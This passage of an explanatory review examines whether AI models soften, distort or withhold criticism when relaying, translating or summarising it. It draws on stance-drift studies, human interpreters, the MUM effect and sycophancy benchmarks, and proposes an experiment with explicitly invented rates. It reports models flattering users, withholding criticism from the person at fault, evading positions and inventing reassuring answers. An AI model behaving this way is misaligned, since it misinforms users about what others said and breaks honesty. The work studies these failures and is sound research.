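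The results for a proposition fill a table of five rows and five columns, called a transition matrix. The entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that a message that starts with stance i ends up as stance j, so each row adds up to 1. If every stance survived, the diagonal would contain only 1s. The stance preservation rate (SPR) is the mean of the diagonal, averaged over all the propositions:

SPR = (T₁₁ + T₂₂ + T₃₃ + T₄₄ + T₅₅) / 5

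Random guessing would score 0.2. None of the nine models exceeded 0.7. GPT-4.1 came closest with 0.686, and GPT-3.5-turbo was last with 0.438. For GPT-5.4, the newest of the nine, the calculation is:

(0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) / 5 = 0.593

GPT-5.4 almost always preserved strong stances and seldom preserved mild ones.

| Stance given to GPT-5.4 | Unchanged | Stronger | Milder or neutral | Opposite side |
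|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | – | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Agree | 14.7% | 77.7% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| Neutral | 70.3% | 29.7% (took a side) | – | – |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 86.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | – | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Liu and colleagues sort these errors into five patterns and average each one over the five starting stances. For GPT-5.4, polarisation, in which a mild stance becomes a strong one on the same side, accounts for 0.328 of the total probability. Deviation from neutrality accounts for 0.059 and flipping to the opposite side for 0.018. Moderation, in which a strong stance becomes mild, accounts for only 0.002, and moderation to neutral rounds to zero. The five patterns add up to 0.407, the difference between the model's score and a perfect one.

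GPT-5.4 turned strong disagreement into mild disagreement less than 1% of the time and practically never turned mild disagreement into neutrality. A model that softened opinions out of habit would often do both. Random misreading doesn't explain the results either, since polarisation exceeded moderation in all nine models.

Every model turned mild disagreement into strong disagreement more often than it turned mild agreement into strong agreement. For Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 82% and 14%. The order of the answer options may explain part of this gap, because GPT-4o-mini exaggerated agreement more often than disagreement (62% against 52%) when the researchers reversed the order.

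Some of the other models preserved strong disagreement less reliably. Qwen3-A3B turned 32% of it into mild disagreement, the most softening by any of the nine models. Llama-4-Maverick turned 34% of it into agreement, which would be a worse failure in a relayed complaint than any degree of softening.

### Writing and reading

Some softening might still not show up in these totals. Since mild disagreement so often ended up as strong, GPT-5.4 might tone an argument down when writing it and back up when reading it. To separate the two steps, Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about one proposition, "The use of AI should be abandoned".

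The writing hardly softened anything. The readers' most common answer matched the intended stance for all 20 arguments meant to agree strongly, all 20 meant to disagree mildly, and 19 of the 20 meant to disagree strongly. But GPT-5.4 read all 20 mildly disagreeing arguments as strong disagreement. On this proposition, a person who read a mildly disagreeing message themselves would have judged it correctly, while a person who relied on an assistant's reading would have expected strong disagreement.

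Mild agreement went wrong earlier. The readers judged that all 20 arguments meant to mildly support abandoning AI opposed it instead. One begins "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully". Perhaps GPT-5.4 could not find a moderate way to defend such an extreme proposal.

In this experiment, "disagree" doesn't mean "criticise". Somebody who disagrees with abandoning AI, for example, is defending AI. None of the arguments targeted anyone who might take offence, so a model that preserves a strong opinion about fuel tax might well soften one about a colleague's competence.

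The instructions probably made mild stances harder to convey, because the model was not allowed to mention its stance and so could not write "I disagree, but only slightly", as a person with a small objection might. Liu and colleagues still raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.775 by having it check its work and reason for longer.

An assistant that relays criticism may make it harsher when the reviewer has chosen mild words on purpose. For example, it might report that "the reviewer objects to this section" when the reviewer wrote that the section "could be a little clearer". A tester who used only harsh letters would not notice this error.

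### What survives a chain of retellings

A message may pass through more than two models. Researchers study this with transmission chains, in which each participant receives the previous participant's version and passes on a new one. When the participants are people, negative information survives well. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* describes chains of written stories in which negative information outlasted positive information. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, negative emotion was one of the strongest influences on which parts of a story people passed on.

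ChatGPT-3, an early chatbot, showed the same preference when Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave it material from earlier studies of people. Across the five experiments in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, it preserved negative and threatening information, among other kinds of content, better than the rest. This result may not hold for newer models.

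A retelling can keep a negative item but soften it, as in the example of the filthy hotel room. Threats and misfortunes in a story are also not criticisms of its readers.

Later researchers ran longer chains with more models. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) started each chain with a text written by a person and gave every model in the chain the same task. They used three tasks and six models, the largest being a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Liu and colleagues cite this work and Acerbi and Stubbersfield's as evidence that changes accumulate in a consistent direction. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that when models translated a text repeatedly, longer chains distorted it more, and adding languages or models often made the distortion worse. A complaint translated from Polish to English to Thai is therefore at greater risk of distortion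 than one translated once, but this finding doesn't show whether criticism or praise is distorted more.

People may not object when a model softens a message. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) had models rewrite texts 100 times in a row, then asked people to read either the original or the final version. It describes the chain of rewrites as a filter whose effects readers may fail to notice or may even reward. Someone who is the target of a complaint has a particular reason to be content with a more pleasant version of it.

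*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling each model to pass a message on "as accurately as possible", as an earlier experiment did, may make models look more faithful than they would be if simply told to relay it. Most users who ask an assistant to forward a complaint probably don't add those words.

Chains of replies behave differently from chains of retellings. In *Emotion Diffusion in Real and Simulated Social Graphs* (2025), a model wrote 31 replies to a neutral message under instructions to stay neutral. A classifier labelled 26 of them positive, along with virtually all the replies in the next round. The classifier may have counted courtesy as enthusiasm. But the result resembles the cheerful answers to gloomy climate posts described earlier, and it suggests that a complaint might fade because an assistant starts responding to it instead of passing it on.

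The matrix from *Stance Drift* can be used to estimate roughly how opinions would change over a longer chain. Suppose the recipient's assistant reports a stance, and the recipient then has GPT-5.4 use that report to write a new message to a third person. Judging by the published averages and how much they varied between propositions, mild disagreement would have less than a 10% chance of staying unchanged through both rounds, compared with more than 95% for strong disagreement.

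### How models word a criticism they have to deliver

Zhao and Hawkins's experiments, introduced in the first section, are closer to delivering criticism than the debate arguments are. Their scenes gave the model the judgement, as a number of hearts, and the model had to choose only the wording.

In the open-ended experiment, Zhao and Hawkins collected replies from 156 people and three models, then sorted the wording into Brown and Levinson's politeness categories. People and models both relied mainly on positive politeness, such as compliments, and negative politeness, such as hedging. They seldom used blunt statements or hints. When a performance was poor, the models often combined a compliment with a criticism.

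In one scene, a character gives a friend's poem zero hearts and wants to be both honest and kind. One model praised the poet's effort and potential, then added that the rhythm and flow could use some improvement. One human participant called the poet talented and predicted that the poem would be superb with more effort. Neither reply conveys the zero rating, but the model's reply at least names a fault the poet could work on.

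The main difference was that people hedged less as their opinion of the performance improved, while models kept hedging even when it was good. This difference was statistically significant but small, and it depends on difficult labelling decisions. Two models drafted the labels and gave exactly the same set only 39.8% of the time, so the researchers corrected the labels by hand.

Hedged praise can also lead people to overlook criticism. If an assistant writes "your analysis seems reasonably sound" about work that its user admires, the recipient may suspect faults that nobody found. A recipient who learns to ignore such hedges may then ignore a real warning, such as "the statistics seem somewhat unreliable".

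The models also differed when Zhao and Hawkins gave them no goal in the multiple-choice experiment. GPT-4o's choices ranked almost exactly as they did when its goal was to inform (a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match). Its preference is much less clear when the correlation is based on how often it chose each option, at 0.64 for informing and 0.59 for being both informative and kind. Llama 3.3 70B's choices were closest to those it made when its goal was to be both. The results still give little reason to assume that all models are equally gentle by default.

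Nobody tested what readers would infer from these replies. The judges who preferred the models' wording already knew how many hearts the performance had received, and were choosing between remarks addressed to somebody else. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that some judges picked whichever reply sounded nicer. An earlier version of their paper left it to future work to test whether listeners can recover what the speaker meant.

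The closest evidence comes from a test in which judges compared a reply written for the work's actual score, given in hearts, with a reply written for a different score. Judges preferred the correctly matched reply about 76% of the time when models had written both, and 71% when people had. The models' wording therefore varied with the quality of the work. A recipient who sees only one reply and no hearts has a harder task, and a useful experiment would ask recipients to guess the score from that reply.

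### An assistant that answers for the sender

Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025), in *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, propose doing without the written message. In their system, one agent interviews the sender, a second turns the interview into structured notes, and a third uses the notes to answer the recipient's questions. They built a version for academic papers, with Anthropic's Claude in all three roles, and tried it on five published computer science papers.

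People judged the notes 85–90% accurate on abstracts and main contributions, but only 60–70% accurate on detailed methods and statistics. The system tended to replace specific details with general statements, so "we achieved 94.3% accuracy" could become "high accuracy was achieved". The same tendency would turn "two of the five figures contradict the text" into "some figures have problems". The notes also sometimes confused research an author was building on with research the author was contrasting with their own, which could make an objection look like an endorsement.

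Rafi and colleagues processed one interview ten times, and a limitation that the author had mentioned appeared in seven sets of notes. A recipient who read one of the other three would not have learned of it. An admitted weakness is the closest these tests come to criticism. Ten runs are too few to establish a rate, and the researchers varied the temperature between runs.

The third agent answered 82% of answerable questions accurately. When the notes didn't contain the answer, it made up a plausible one 31% of the time, and it rarely expressed uncertainty. These figures are preliminary and come from 50 questions about papers. None of the questions involved a complaint, but people who receive criticism tend to ask questions about it. If the colleague asked such an assistant whether the analyst would accept the report once the statistics were fixed, the assistant might make up a reassuring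 answer because the notes wouldn't contain one.

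## Why human intermediaries soften, and which reasons apply to a model

Human intermediaries also change criticism when they pass it on, and researchers have asked them why. Many of their reasons concern how other people might react, such as a client taking offence or a listener blaming the intermediary. Few of these reasons apply when someone privately asks a model what a letter says.

### How interpreters handle rudeness

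In *Interpreting impoliteness and over-politeness*, Xiang, Zheng and Feng had 11 professional interpreters and 11 students interpret between a Chinese and a British businessman, both played by lecturers. The two men haggled over a discount in one scene, and in a second the Chinese businessman tried to give his guest a painting. Ten bilingual linguists rated five of the scripted remarks as impolite, including "The foreigner is so cunning", and six as too polite, including the host's insistence that his guest take the painting.

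The professionals left out about 30% of these remarks, and the students about 22%. The professionals made 29 of their 38 omissions on purpose, for example because a remark "may offend the other side". The students mostly left remarks out because they couldn't think of the words. Both groups also reworded much of what they kept. The linguists judged that 92% of the professionals' changes to impolite remarks, and 76% of the students', reduced the threat to face. One remark could contain several changes, and these two percentages exclude literal renderings, so they don't show what share of the rude remarks came out milder.

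Few of the remarks were criticisms. Three of the five impolite ones were about refusing the painting. "Cunning" comes between "Ten percent off?" and "Fine", where it sounds like an aside that the speaker didn't mean his guest to hear. An interpreter who dropped it may therefore have done what the speaker wanted. But one student, trying to be polite, reversed the guest's answer. The guest said he felt very awkward about taking the painting, and the student's Chinese version said it was a great honour to take it.

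Some professionals protected themselves by adding phrases such as "he insists that". One explained, "I don't want to offend the client myself." These phrases leave the content intact, and a model can do the same by writing "the reviewer says that" before a harsh sentence.

Wang (2025), in *The Speaker Is Being Impolite. How Is the Interpreter Interpreting That?*, studied how 18 conference interpreters put a speech full of attacks into Chinese over Zoom. Nigel Farage, a leading campaigner for Britain's exit from the European Union, gave the speech to the European Parliament just after the 2016 referendum. Wang identified 18 impolite passages, which gave 324 renderings. The interpreters made 61% of them milder, kept 20% at full force, misrepresented 14% and left out 4%. They made only two of the 324 harsher. The figures for passages of criticism were similar, with 65% milder and 21% at full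 force. Farage told the members that "virtually none of you have ever done a proper job in your lives". One interpreter changed this to say that some of them may not have done a proper job.

Two studies of interpreting in real sessions of the European Parliament gave conflicting results. By Wang's account, Bartłomiejczyk's *Face Threats in Interpreting* (2016) found much the same pattern among English–Polish interpreters, who softened 62% of impolite remarks, kept 23% at full force and removed 10%. Magnifico and Defrancq's *Impoliteness in interpreting* (2016) reported nearly the reverse for English–French and English–Dutch interpreters, who kept 62% at full force and softened 25%. These figures count against Wang's view that interpreters soften rudeness whatever the languages. The two studies used closely related theories to identify rudeness, so the difference may lie in the speeches or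 in the interpreters' working habits.

Wang interviewed the interpreters right after the task. They had generally softened passages on purpose, to avoid conflict or because past clients had told them not to interpret rudeness. One worried that listeners would think the interpreter was rude, which could damage the interpreter's career. Others gave practical reasons, such as not knowing enough rude expressions or having learned to keep a calm voice. The interpreters blamed their omissions and misrepresentations on the speed of the speech.

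Farage was attacking members of the European Parliament. Wang told the interpreters that visiting Chinese officials would be in the audience, though none were. The interpreters therefore softened attacks on people who would not hear their version, which suggests that the habit can persist without its usual reason. Long experience may weaken the habit. Of the three interpreters with more than ten years' experience, two kept 11 of the 18 passages at full force, but the third kept only 3 and misrepresented 8, so the evidence is weak.

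### Bad news that stops with the messenger

Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes how Rosen and Tesser tested it in 1970. Each of 36 participants heard that another person, who was out of the room, should call home for some good or bad news. When that person, an actor, came in, 35 of the 36 mentioned the message. When the news was good, 82% also said it was good. When it was bad, only 26% said so, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything else, and most passed on only the instruction to call home.

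Two years later, Tesser, Rosen and Conlee varied who heard the news. When the person affected walked in, all the participants with good news passed it on, but only half of those with bad news did. When an uninvolved person walked in, 85% of participants mentioned the call and said whether the news was good or bad. Head and colleagues conclude that people are reluctant to pass on bad news only when the listener is the person it affects.

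People sometimes hold back bad news even from a person they will probably never meet. O'Neal, Levine and Frank (1979, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*) left postcards on public transport in five European cities as if someone had lost them. When the message was important, people sent on the cards with good news more often than those with bad news.

Researchers disagree about whom this reluctance protects. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, describes a 1987 experiment by Bond and Anderson in which participants told someone the result of a supposed intelligence test. Participants who thought the test-taker could see them took longest to announce a failure, while those who thought they couldn't be seen announced failures about as quickly as successes. Bond and Anderson concluded that people hesitate mainly to avoid looking heartless. If the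 thought of causing pain had held them back, the unseen participants would have hesitated too.

The people in that experiment were strangers. Dibble had 165 women give a test result to a friend or a stranger. They again took longer to give bad news, but friendship made no significant difference. Some of the women also questioned whether the test was valid, but only when the score was low. Their remarks resemble a model's comment that a harsh reviewer surely means well, since both give the recipient a reason to discount the criticism.

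*It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017) supports the kinder explanation. Students imagined that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam mark and that the friend then asked about it in person, by text or by email. They were far more reluctant to reveal a fail than a pass (5.4 against 2.3 on a seven-point scale), however the friend asked. Their reluctance was closely linked to a fear of distressing the friend and only weakly to a fear of blame. But people may credit themselves with kinder motives in an imagined situation than they act on in a real one. A friend also knows who sent an email, so the sender could still worry about blame, and people could withhold bad news for both reasons at once.

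People do deliver bad news when it is their job. In Head and colleagues' experiment, students played managers who had to tell subordinates whether their budget requests had succeeded. They chose to deliver bad news in person more often than by telephone or in writing. Head and colleagues suggest that a meeting lets a manager see how the listener reacts, explain the decision and offer some hope. A pause can also help, and two experiments in *Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, Wisner and colleagues, 2015) support the idea that delaying bad news is a form of politeness. A human messenger can therefore soften a criticism without changing its wording, but a model that answers in text can soften it only through words.

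People who choose gentler words can mislead without lying. In *Truth and Investment*, DePaulo and Bell (1996) had 94 students discuss paintings with an art student who claimed that some were her own work or her favourites. Even students urged to be honest were not completely honest about the paintings she cared about. They avoided giving a verdict, or listed a disliked painting's good points and left her to draw the wrong conclusion. The students were giving their own opinions, not passing on someone else's, but a summary that keeps a reviewer's compliment and drops the verdict misleads in the same way.

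### When the target asks in private

These studies suggest at least four motives, and each leads to different changes. An intermediary who wants to spare the target leaves out whatever hurts most. One who wants to protect the author's standing removes what makes the author look unreasonable, as when one of Wang's interpreters turned Farage's threat about trade into an invitation to make sensible deals. One who wants to protect the relationship between author and target plays down refusals and ultimatums. One who only wants to protect himself can say "he insists that" and translate the rest in full.

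Suppose a man gives a model a letter from his sister, in a language he reads badly, and asks what she wrote. The letter reads, "You left me alone with our mother for six years. I don't want you at her funeral." A model that softened this might tell him that she felt unsupported and would prefer a small funeral.

None of the four motives gives the model a good reason to write that. The sister isn't taking part in the conversation, so no exchange will break down if the model reports her words accurately. She chose those words, so it is up to her whether to risk looking harsh. The model has no friendship with either of them and no career to damage. The remaining motive is to spare the brother's feelings, but he asked what the letter says. If he believes the mild version, he may buy a plane ticket and turn up at the funeral.

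One weakness of this argument is that the brother and sister will still have a relationship after the chat ends, so a well-meaning person might soften her letter in the hope that they will make up. But the brother would then be answering a letter she didn't write. Xiang and colleagues cite case studies of business visits and conferences in which interpreters left out offensive remarks to protect people's face, but this increased misunderstanding and tension.

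The brother also asked before he knew what the letter said, and he may not have been ready to learn that his sister had banned him from a funeral. That is a good reason to warn him or ask how much he wants to know, but it doesn't justify misreporting the letter.

The company behind the model has something to lose if users dislike the answers. Training a model on users' ratings could therefore produce behaviour that looks like self-protection, even though the model has no reputation to defend. This could explain why a model softens the letter, but the brother shouldn't accept it as a justification.

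The argument shows only that the softening lacks a justification. It doesn't predict what a model will do. Models learn from text by people who often had someone's feelings to spare, and they may copy the softening without the reason for it. Wang's interpreters similarly softened the speech for listeners whom nobody had insulted. A developer can't defend a softened private translation just by pointing out that human interpreters soften too, because their reasons may not apply.

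### When other people are involved

The sister might instead ask a model to translate her letter into her brother's language. He is then a second party, and she might welcome advice about how he will take the letter. The model can tell her that the sentence about the funeral will be hard to take back. She should decide whether to change it, because she has to live with the result.

Someone uninvolved, such as the lawyer handling the mother's estate, might ask for a summary of the letter. The lawyer's feelings aren't at stake, and people in the waiting-room experiment were mostly willing to give bad news to somebody it didn't concern. Softening the letter might protect the brother's reputation, but the lawyer needs to know about the quarrel before inviting both sides to the same meeting.

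Live interpreting is different because a second party is present. If the brother and sister argue on the phone through a model, a harsh sentence gets an answer within seconds, and softening it may keep them talking. The listener can also hear some of the anger in the speaker's voice, which a person reading a softened letter can't. Some of Wang's interpreters didn't reproduce Farage's shouting because the audience could hear it. But the sister may want her brother to know exactly how angry she is. The risk that the conversation will break down is a reason for the model to consider softening, but both speakers should know if it does so. It would have less excuse in court, where the codes require interpreters to render insults in full.

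A mediator's task is to reduce hostility. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) had twelve models assess 737 heated Reddit discussions and write messages to calm them. For six of the models, the researchers also used a small language model to simulate the users' replies. They report that mediation reduced hostile words and exclamation marks, but the simulated users argued nearly as much as before. Real people might react differently.

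These mediators added their own message to the discussion, and each side could still read what the other had written, so the mediators didn't have to misreport anyone. When a mediator carries messages between people in separate rooms, each side needs to know which words came from the other and which from the mediator.

### Care for an asker who may be hurt

The wish to spare the target is the only motive that still partly applies in the private case. The brother has just lost his mother and may be reading the letter alone. A kind friend translating it aloud wouldn't begin with the sentence about the funeral and then fall silent, and a model can reasonably consider his distress too when it answers.

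The model can do so without changing the letter. For example, it could write: "Your sister is very angry, and she says she doesn't want you at the funeral. Would you like her exact words?" He learns this before he books a flight, and he can decide when to read the rest. The model can then translate the letter in full and offer to help him answer it.

A model can also soften a letter by adding remarks. "She is clearly speaking out of grief" is a guess about the sister's motives, and it can lead her brother to take her demand less seriously. If the model puts a warning before every mildly worded review, it can make the criticism seem worse than it is. The model should describe what the letter contains without excusing it, and save warnings for letters that are likely to hurt.

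The case is more serious if the brother has said he is thinking of killing himself. It may then be right to hold the translation back and help him first. The model should tell him it hasn't translated the letter yet, so he knows he can still ask for it. If it gives him a softened version instead, he won't know there is more to ask for.

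## Telling sycophancy apart from other causes

If a model did tell the brother that his sister "felt unsupported", at least four causes could explain it. Each would produce a different pattern of responses when the model is given other letters or asked by other people.

If sycophancy is the cause, the model should soften criticism more when the asker is the target, so the brother would get a milder version than the lawyer who handles the estate. If flattening is the cause, praise should shrink too, as it did in the rephrased tweets. If the sister had called him "the best brother anyone could have", that might become "a supportive brother". If the cause is safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful or offensive text, the model should change only the offensive wording, whoever asks. It would remove a swear word but leave "I don't want you at her funeral" alone. Compression removes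 detail regardless of tone, so a one-line summary that dropped the six years of caring for their mother would probably drop the date of the funeral as well.

Several of these causes can act at once, and a single output is usually consistent with more than one of them. Telling them apart requires many outputs and a controlled comparison.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The tester writes pairs of letters that differ in one sentence, which is a criticism in one letter (e.g. "The methods section is careless and will embarrass us") and praise of similar strength in the other (e.g. "The methods section is meticulous and will do us credit"). Both letters also contain a neutral fact, such as the report's length of 41 pages.

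The model receives each letter with one of three introductions. "A colleague wrote this about my report" makes the user the target of the criticism, "I wrote this about a colleague's report" makes the user its author, and "I found this in an old file" makes the user a stranger to it. Every request ends with "Summarise it for my records", so that the summary is not meant for anyone else.

Testing whether safety training is the cause requires a third letter that makes the same criticism in cruder words, such as "The methods section is crap and will embarrass us." Raters who don't know who made the request then judge whether the model weakened or omitted each criticism.

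The rates in the next table are invented. They show how often an item would be weaker or missing if only one cause operated and ordinary mistakes affected 10% of items.

| Only cause at work | Civil criticism, target asks | Civil criticism, stranger asks | Praise, stranger asks | Crude criticism, stranger asks | Neutral fact, stranger asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
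| Flattening | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Safety training | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Compression | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A real model would probably show a mixture. Suppose it gave these results, also invented, for the civil letters:

| Weaker or missing | Target asks | Author asks | Stranger asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | 58% | 33% | 35% |
| Matched praise | 22% | 24% | 25% |

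The effect of being the target is the extra loss of criticism minus any extra loss of praise:

(58 − 35) − (22 − 25) = 26 percentage points

This part looks like sycophancy. In the stranger's results, which show what happens without it, a quarter of the praise was still weakened or lost, possibly through flattening, compression or mistakes. If the neutral fact went missing 20% of the time, compression would probably explain most of that loss. The tester could check by asking for a translation, which doesn't require leaving anything out.

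The version for the stranger also lost 10 percentage points more of the criticism than of the praise. None of the four causes explains this well, because the wording was civil and the stranger had nothing at stake. The model may have a habit of wording criticism gently, perhaps learned from tactful people.

A stranger is a better baseline than the author, because it is hard to predict what would please an author. She might want her words at full strength or prefer a version that makes her sound reasonable.

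With 100 letters in each of the four groups used in the calculation, the margin of error on the 26 points would be about 18 points either way. Using the same letters for every asker should narrow it. Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, since a model might reasonably give the person being reviewed the list of corrections first and drop the rest because the corrections are more useful to them. That reason couldn't justify turning "careless" into "could be more detailed".

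No published study appears to have run this experiment on criticism that a model translates, summarises or delivers. The closest evidence comes from studies of models giving their own opinions.

### The same post from a stranger and from the user

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one condition, the researchers asked the model to comment on "the narrator's actions", using five wordings and taking the majority verdict. In the other, they sent the same post as the user's own message. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer implied that the person had acted wrongly, and its judgements agreed well with those of three human annotators.

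All seven models made fewer criticisms when they were talking to the person concerned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld the smallest share of the critical judgements it had made about a stranger, at 27.7%, and Llama 3.3 70B withheld the largest, at 46.3%. GPT-5 withheld 40.6%.

Few judgements moved the other way. Claude never criticised a user after clearing the same person as a stranger, while Llama did so in 4.0% of cases and GPT-5 in 3.5%. These percentages rest on very few posts because the models had cleared so few strangers, and Llama's 4.0% is one post out of 25. The raw counts are more persuasive. Llama dropped its criticism in 81 posts and added criticism in one, whereas random variation would have produced similar numbers in both directions.

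The size of the effect is uncertain because the models were explicitly asked to comment on the stranger's actions, while the user's version contained only the post. An answer that offered sympathy without discussing right or wrong counted as finding no fault. Some of the criticism may therefore be missing because the user's version didn't ask for an evaluation. Adding "please evaluate my actions" to that version would settle this.

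Li and colleagues also used 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, where they could distinguish softening from reversal. Llama partly agreed with the user on 46.8% of the opinions it had rejected when they came from a stranger. The models rarely or never moved from disagreement to full agreement. GPT-5 stopped taking a position on 23.5% of the opinions it had partly agreed with and 17.6% of those it had rejected. The researchers call this withdrawal evasive sycophancy. In one type of evasion, a user complained of hypocrisy between political groups, citing hostile comments online, and the model replied only that online discussions can become heated.

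### When the user is sad or lonely

Another test added a description of how the user had been feeling to the system prompt, a background instruction that the user doesn't see. Loneliness raised the share of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points across the seven models, and distress raised it by 10.3. Sadness had a smaller average effect than distress. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most susceptible, with increases of 17 to 25 points depending on the emotion.

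This comparison is cleaner than the one between user and stranger because both versions came from the user and neither asked for an evaluation. Concern for vulnerable people can't be the whole explanation, because joy also raised the share, by 7.8 points. Any mention of feelings may make a conversation more personal and criticism less likely.

On the unpopular opinions, users' negative emotions mostly made the models avoid taking a position. When the user was angry, GPT-4o's rate of moving from disagreement to no position rose by 63 points, but GPT-4o had initially disagreed with only about 38 of the 400 opinions.

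The source of the emotional cue also mattered. The background instruction hardly changed Claude's behaviour, but when users themselves mentioned feeling distressed, Claude withheld criticism of their conduct 16 points more often. A brother who writes "I've been in a terrible state since Mum died, what does this letter say?" gives the model that kind of cue.

In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) found a similar tendency in nine open-weight models. They kept each situation the same and added a line in which the user sought reassurance or expressed distress. Both additions often made the models more likely to side with the user. The effects varied between models and tasks, and some models sided with the user so often in the neutral version that the added line could not raise the rate much.

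### Why the results may not carry over to a relay

The models in these experiments withheld their own verdicts, whereas a model summarising the analyst's note would have to alter someone else's, which could reduce the effect. The colleague has asked what the note says, so a full answer includes the criticism. The model has the source text, and copying from it may be easier than composing something kinder. It can also write "the analyst thinks" to make clear that the harsh opinion isn't its own.

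But there are reasons to expect some of the effect to remain. In both cases the model is addressing the person at fault, and it might write gently to that person out of habit whenever it mentions their conduct. Criticism is also easier to soften when the model is relaying it than when it is giving an opinion, because a summary has to leave something out anyway.

Reddit's Am I the Asshole forum could supply the material for a direct test, because its posts attract blunt replies. A tester could ask a model to summarise one of these replies twice, once for the person who wrote the post and once for a stranger. Until somebody does this, it would be wrong to take the 27.7% to 46.3% as an estimate of how often models soften relayed criticism.

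### How much models protect the user's face

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines social sycophancy as the excessive preservation of a user's face. Its benchmark, ELEPHANT, originally measured five forms of this, including comforting the user, hedging and accepting the user's account of the problem. In one example, a user left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because a park had no bins. GPT-4o told the user that the intention to clean up was "commendable", while a human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home.

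On 3,027 requests for personal advice, eight models used the face-saving behaviours much more often than people did.

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 76% | 22% |
| Indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggesting only coping or reflection | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 90% | 60% |

The average gap is about 47 percentage points. When the forum Am I the Asshole had blamed the writer of a post, the models cleared the writer in 42% of cases on average, ranging from 18% to 65%.

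The models were gentler than the people who answered the same questions, but these figures don't show that this was because the asker was involved, since every question came from the person concerned. A model that hedged everything it wrote, even on impersonal topics, would also score high on indirect language.

A later version of the benchmark added a test in which the model is given both sides of the same conflict, in separate conversations. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong counts as morally sycophantic. This comes closer to the experiment with three askers, but it still can't distinguish a model that sides with whoever is asking from one that is lenient to everybody, because no stranger asks about the same two people. A model that never blamed anyone would get the worst possible score.

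Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used this version on newer models. They compared the chat apps that the public uses with the programming interface, or API, through which researchers usually run their tests. Averaged over the four behaviours they measured, the rates were:

| Model | API | Chat app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
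| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Indirectness, which includes softened criticism, was more common in the app than through the API for all four models, by 31 percentage points for Claude. But on the test with two sides, DeepSeek cleared both people in 82.3% of conflicts through the API and only 43.0% in the app. The study couldn't identify what caused these differences, though hidden instructions in the apps are one possibility. Most of the experiments on relayed text probably also used an API, so they may understate how much softening ordinary users see.

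A model can use gentle language without withholding its judgement. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models a short description of the user's age, job and personality. The models then offered more comfort and hedged more. But they assigned responsibility much as before on posts from Am I the Asshole, and they challenged the user's assumptions more often when giving personal advice. They became more open to the user's position only in debates. Courtesy and severity varied separately here, as they did across the versions of the analyst's demand.

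Researchers also disagree about whether softened criticism counts as sycophancy. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026), Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74. Subtler ways of deferring to the user as a person, which include leaving out feedback that might hurt, averaged only 0.14 as a group. Two experts could therefore agree on every change in a softened summary and still disagree about whether it was sycophantic. Researchers can avoid much of that dispute by asking whether the changes depend on who requested the summary.

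### Comments on students' work

Models can also sound positive when the person they are assessing hasn't asked them anything. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared teachers' comments on 3,041 answers by computer science students with comments from three models. Each model received the question, the student's answer and an ideal answer, and had to give marks and a comment.

On answers that teachers had marked 0 to 2 out of 10, the teachers' comments had an average sentiment of −0.07 on a scale from −1 to +1, while the models' averages were between +0.17 and +0.26. Teachers praised something in 22.6% of these answers and the models in 47% to 57%. Teachers pointed out a misunderstanding in 31.5% and the models in 5% to 7%. The models were more likely to say that something was missing and suggest an improvement.

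The sentiment scores probably exaggerate the difference. They come from VADER, the word-list program, which counts "improve" as a positive word, so suggestions can raise a comment's score. The models made suggestions in at least 60% of their comments on the worst answers, while teachers did so in 3.3%. The gap in identifying misunderstandings doesn't depend on VADER, but it was measured by searching for words such as "incorrect". The models' comments were also less than half as long as the teachers'.

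On average, DeepSeek gave lower marks than the teachers but still wrote mostly positive comments. So it could recognise a poor answer, but the comment's tone didn't reflect the judgement behind the mark. A student who read only the comment would have got the wrong impression of their work.

Sycophancy towards the asker doesn't explain this well, because the students didn't give the models their task. Flattening doesn't fit either, because it would have weakened the praise, and the models praised more than the teachers did. It looks more like the general habit of gentle wording in the invented results above. But the models were writing their own comments here, and a model with this habit might still pass on a teacher's "you have misunderstood recursion" accurately, because the teacher has already found the misunderstanding.

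### Models trained to be warmer

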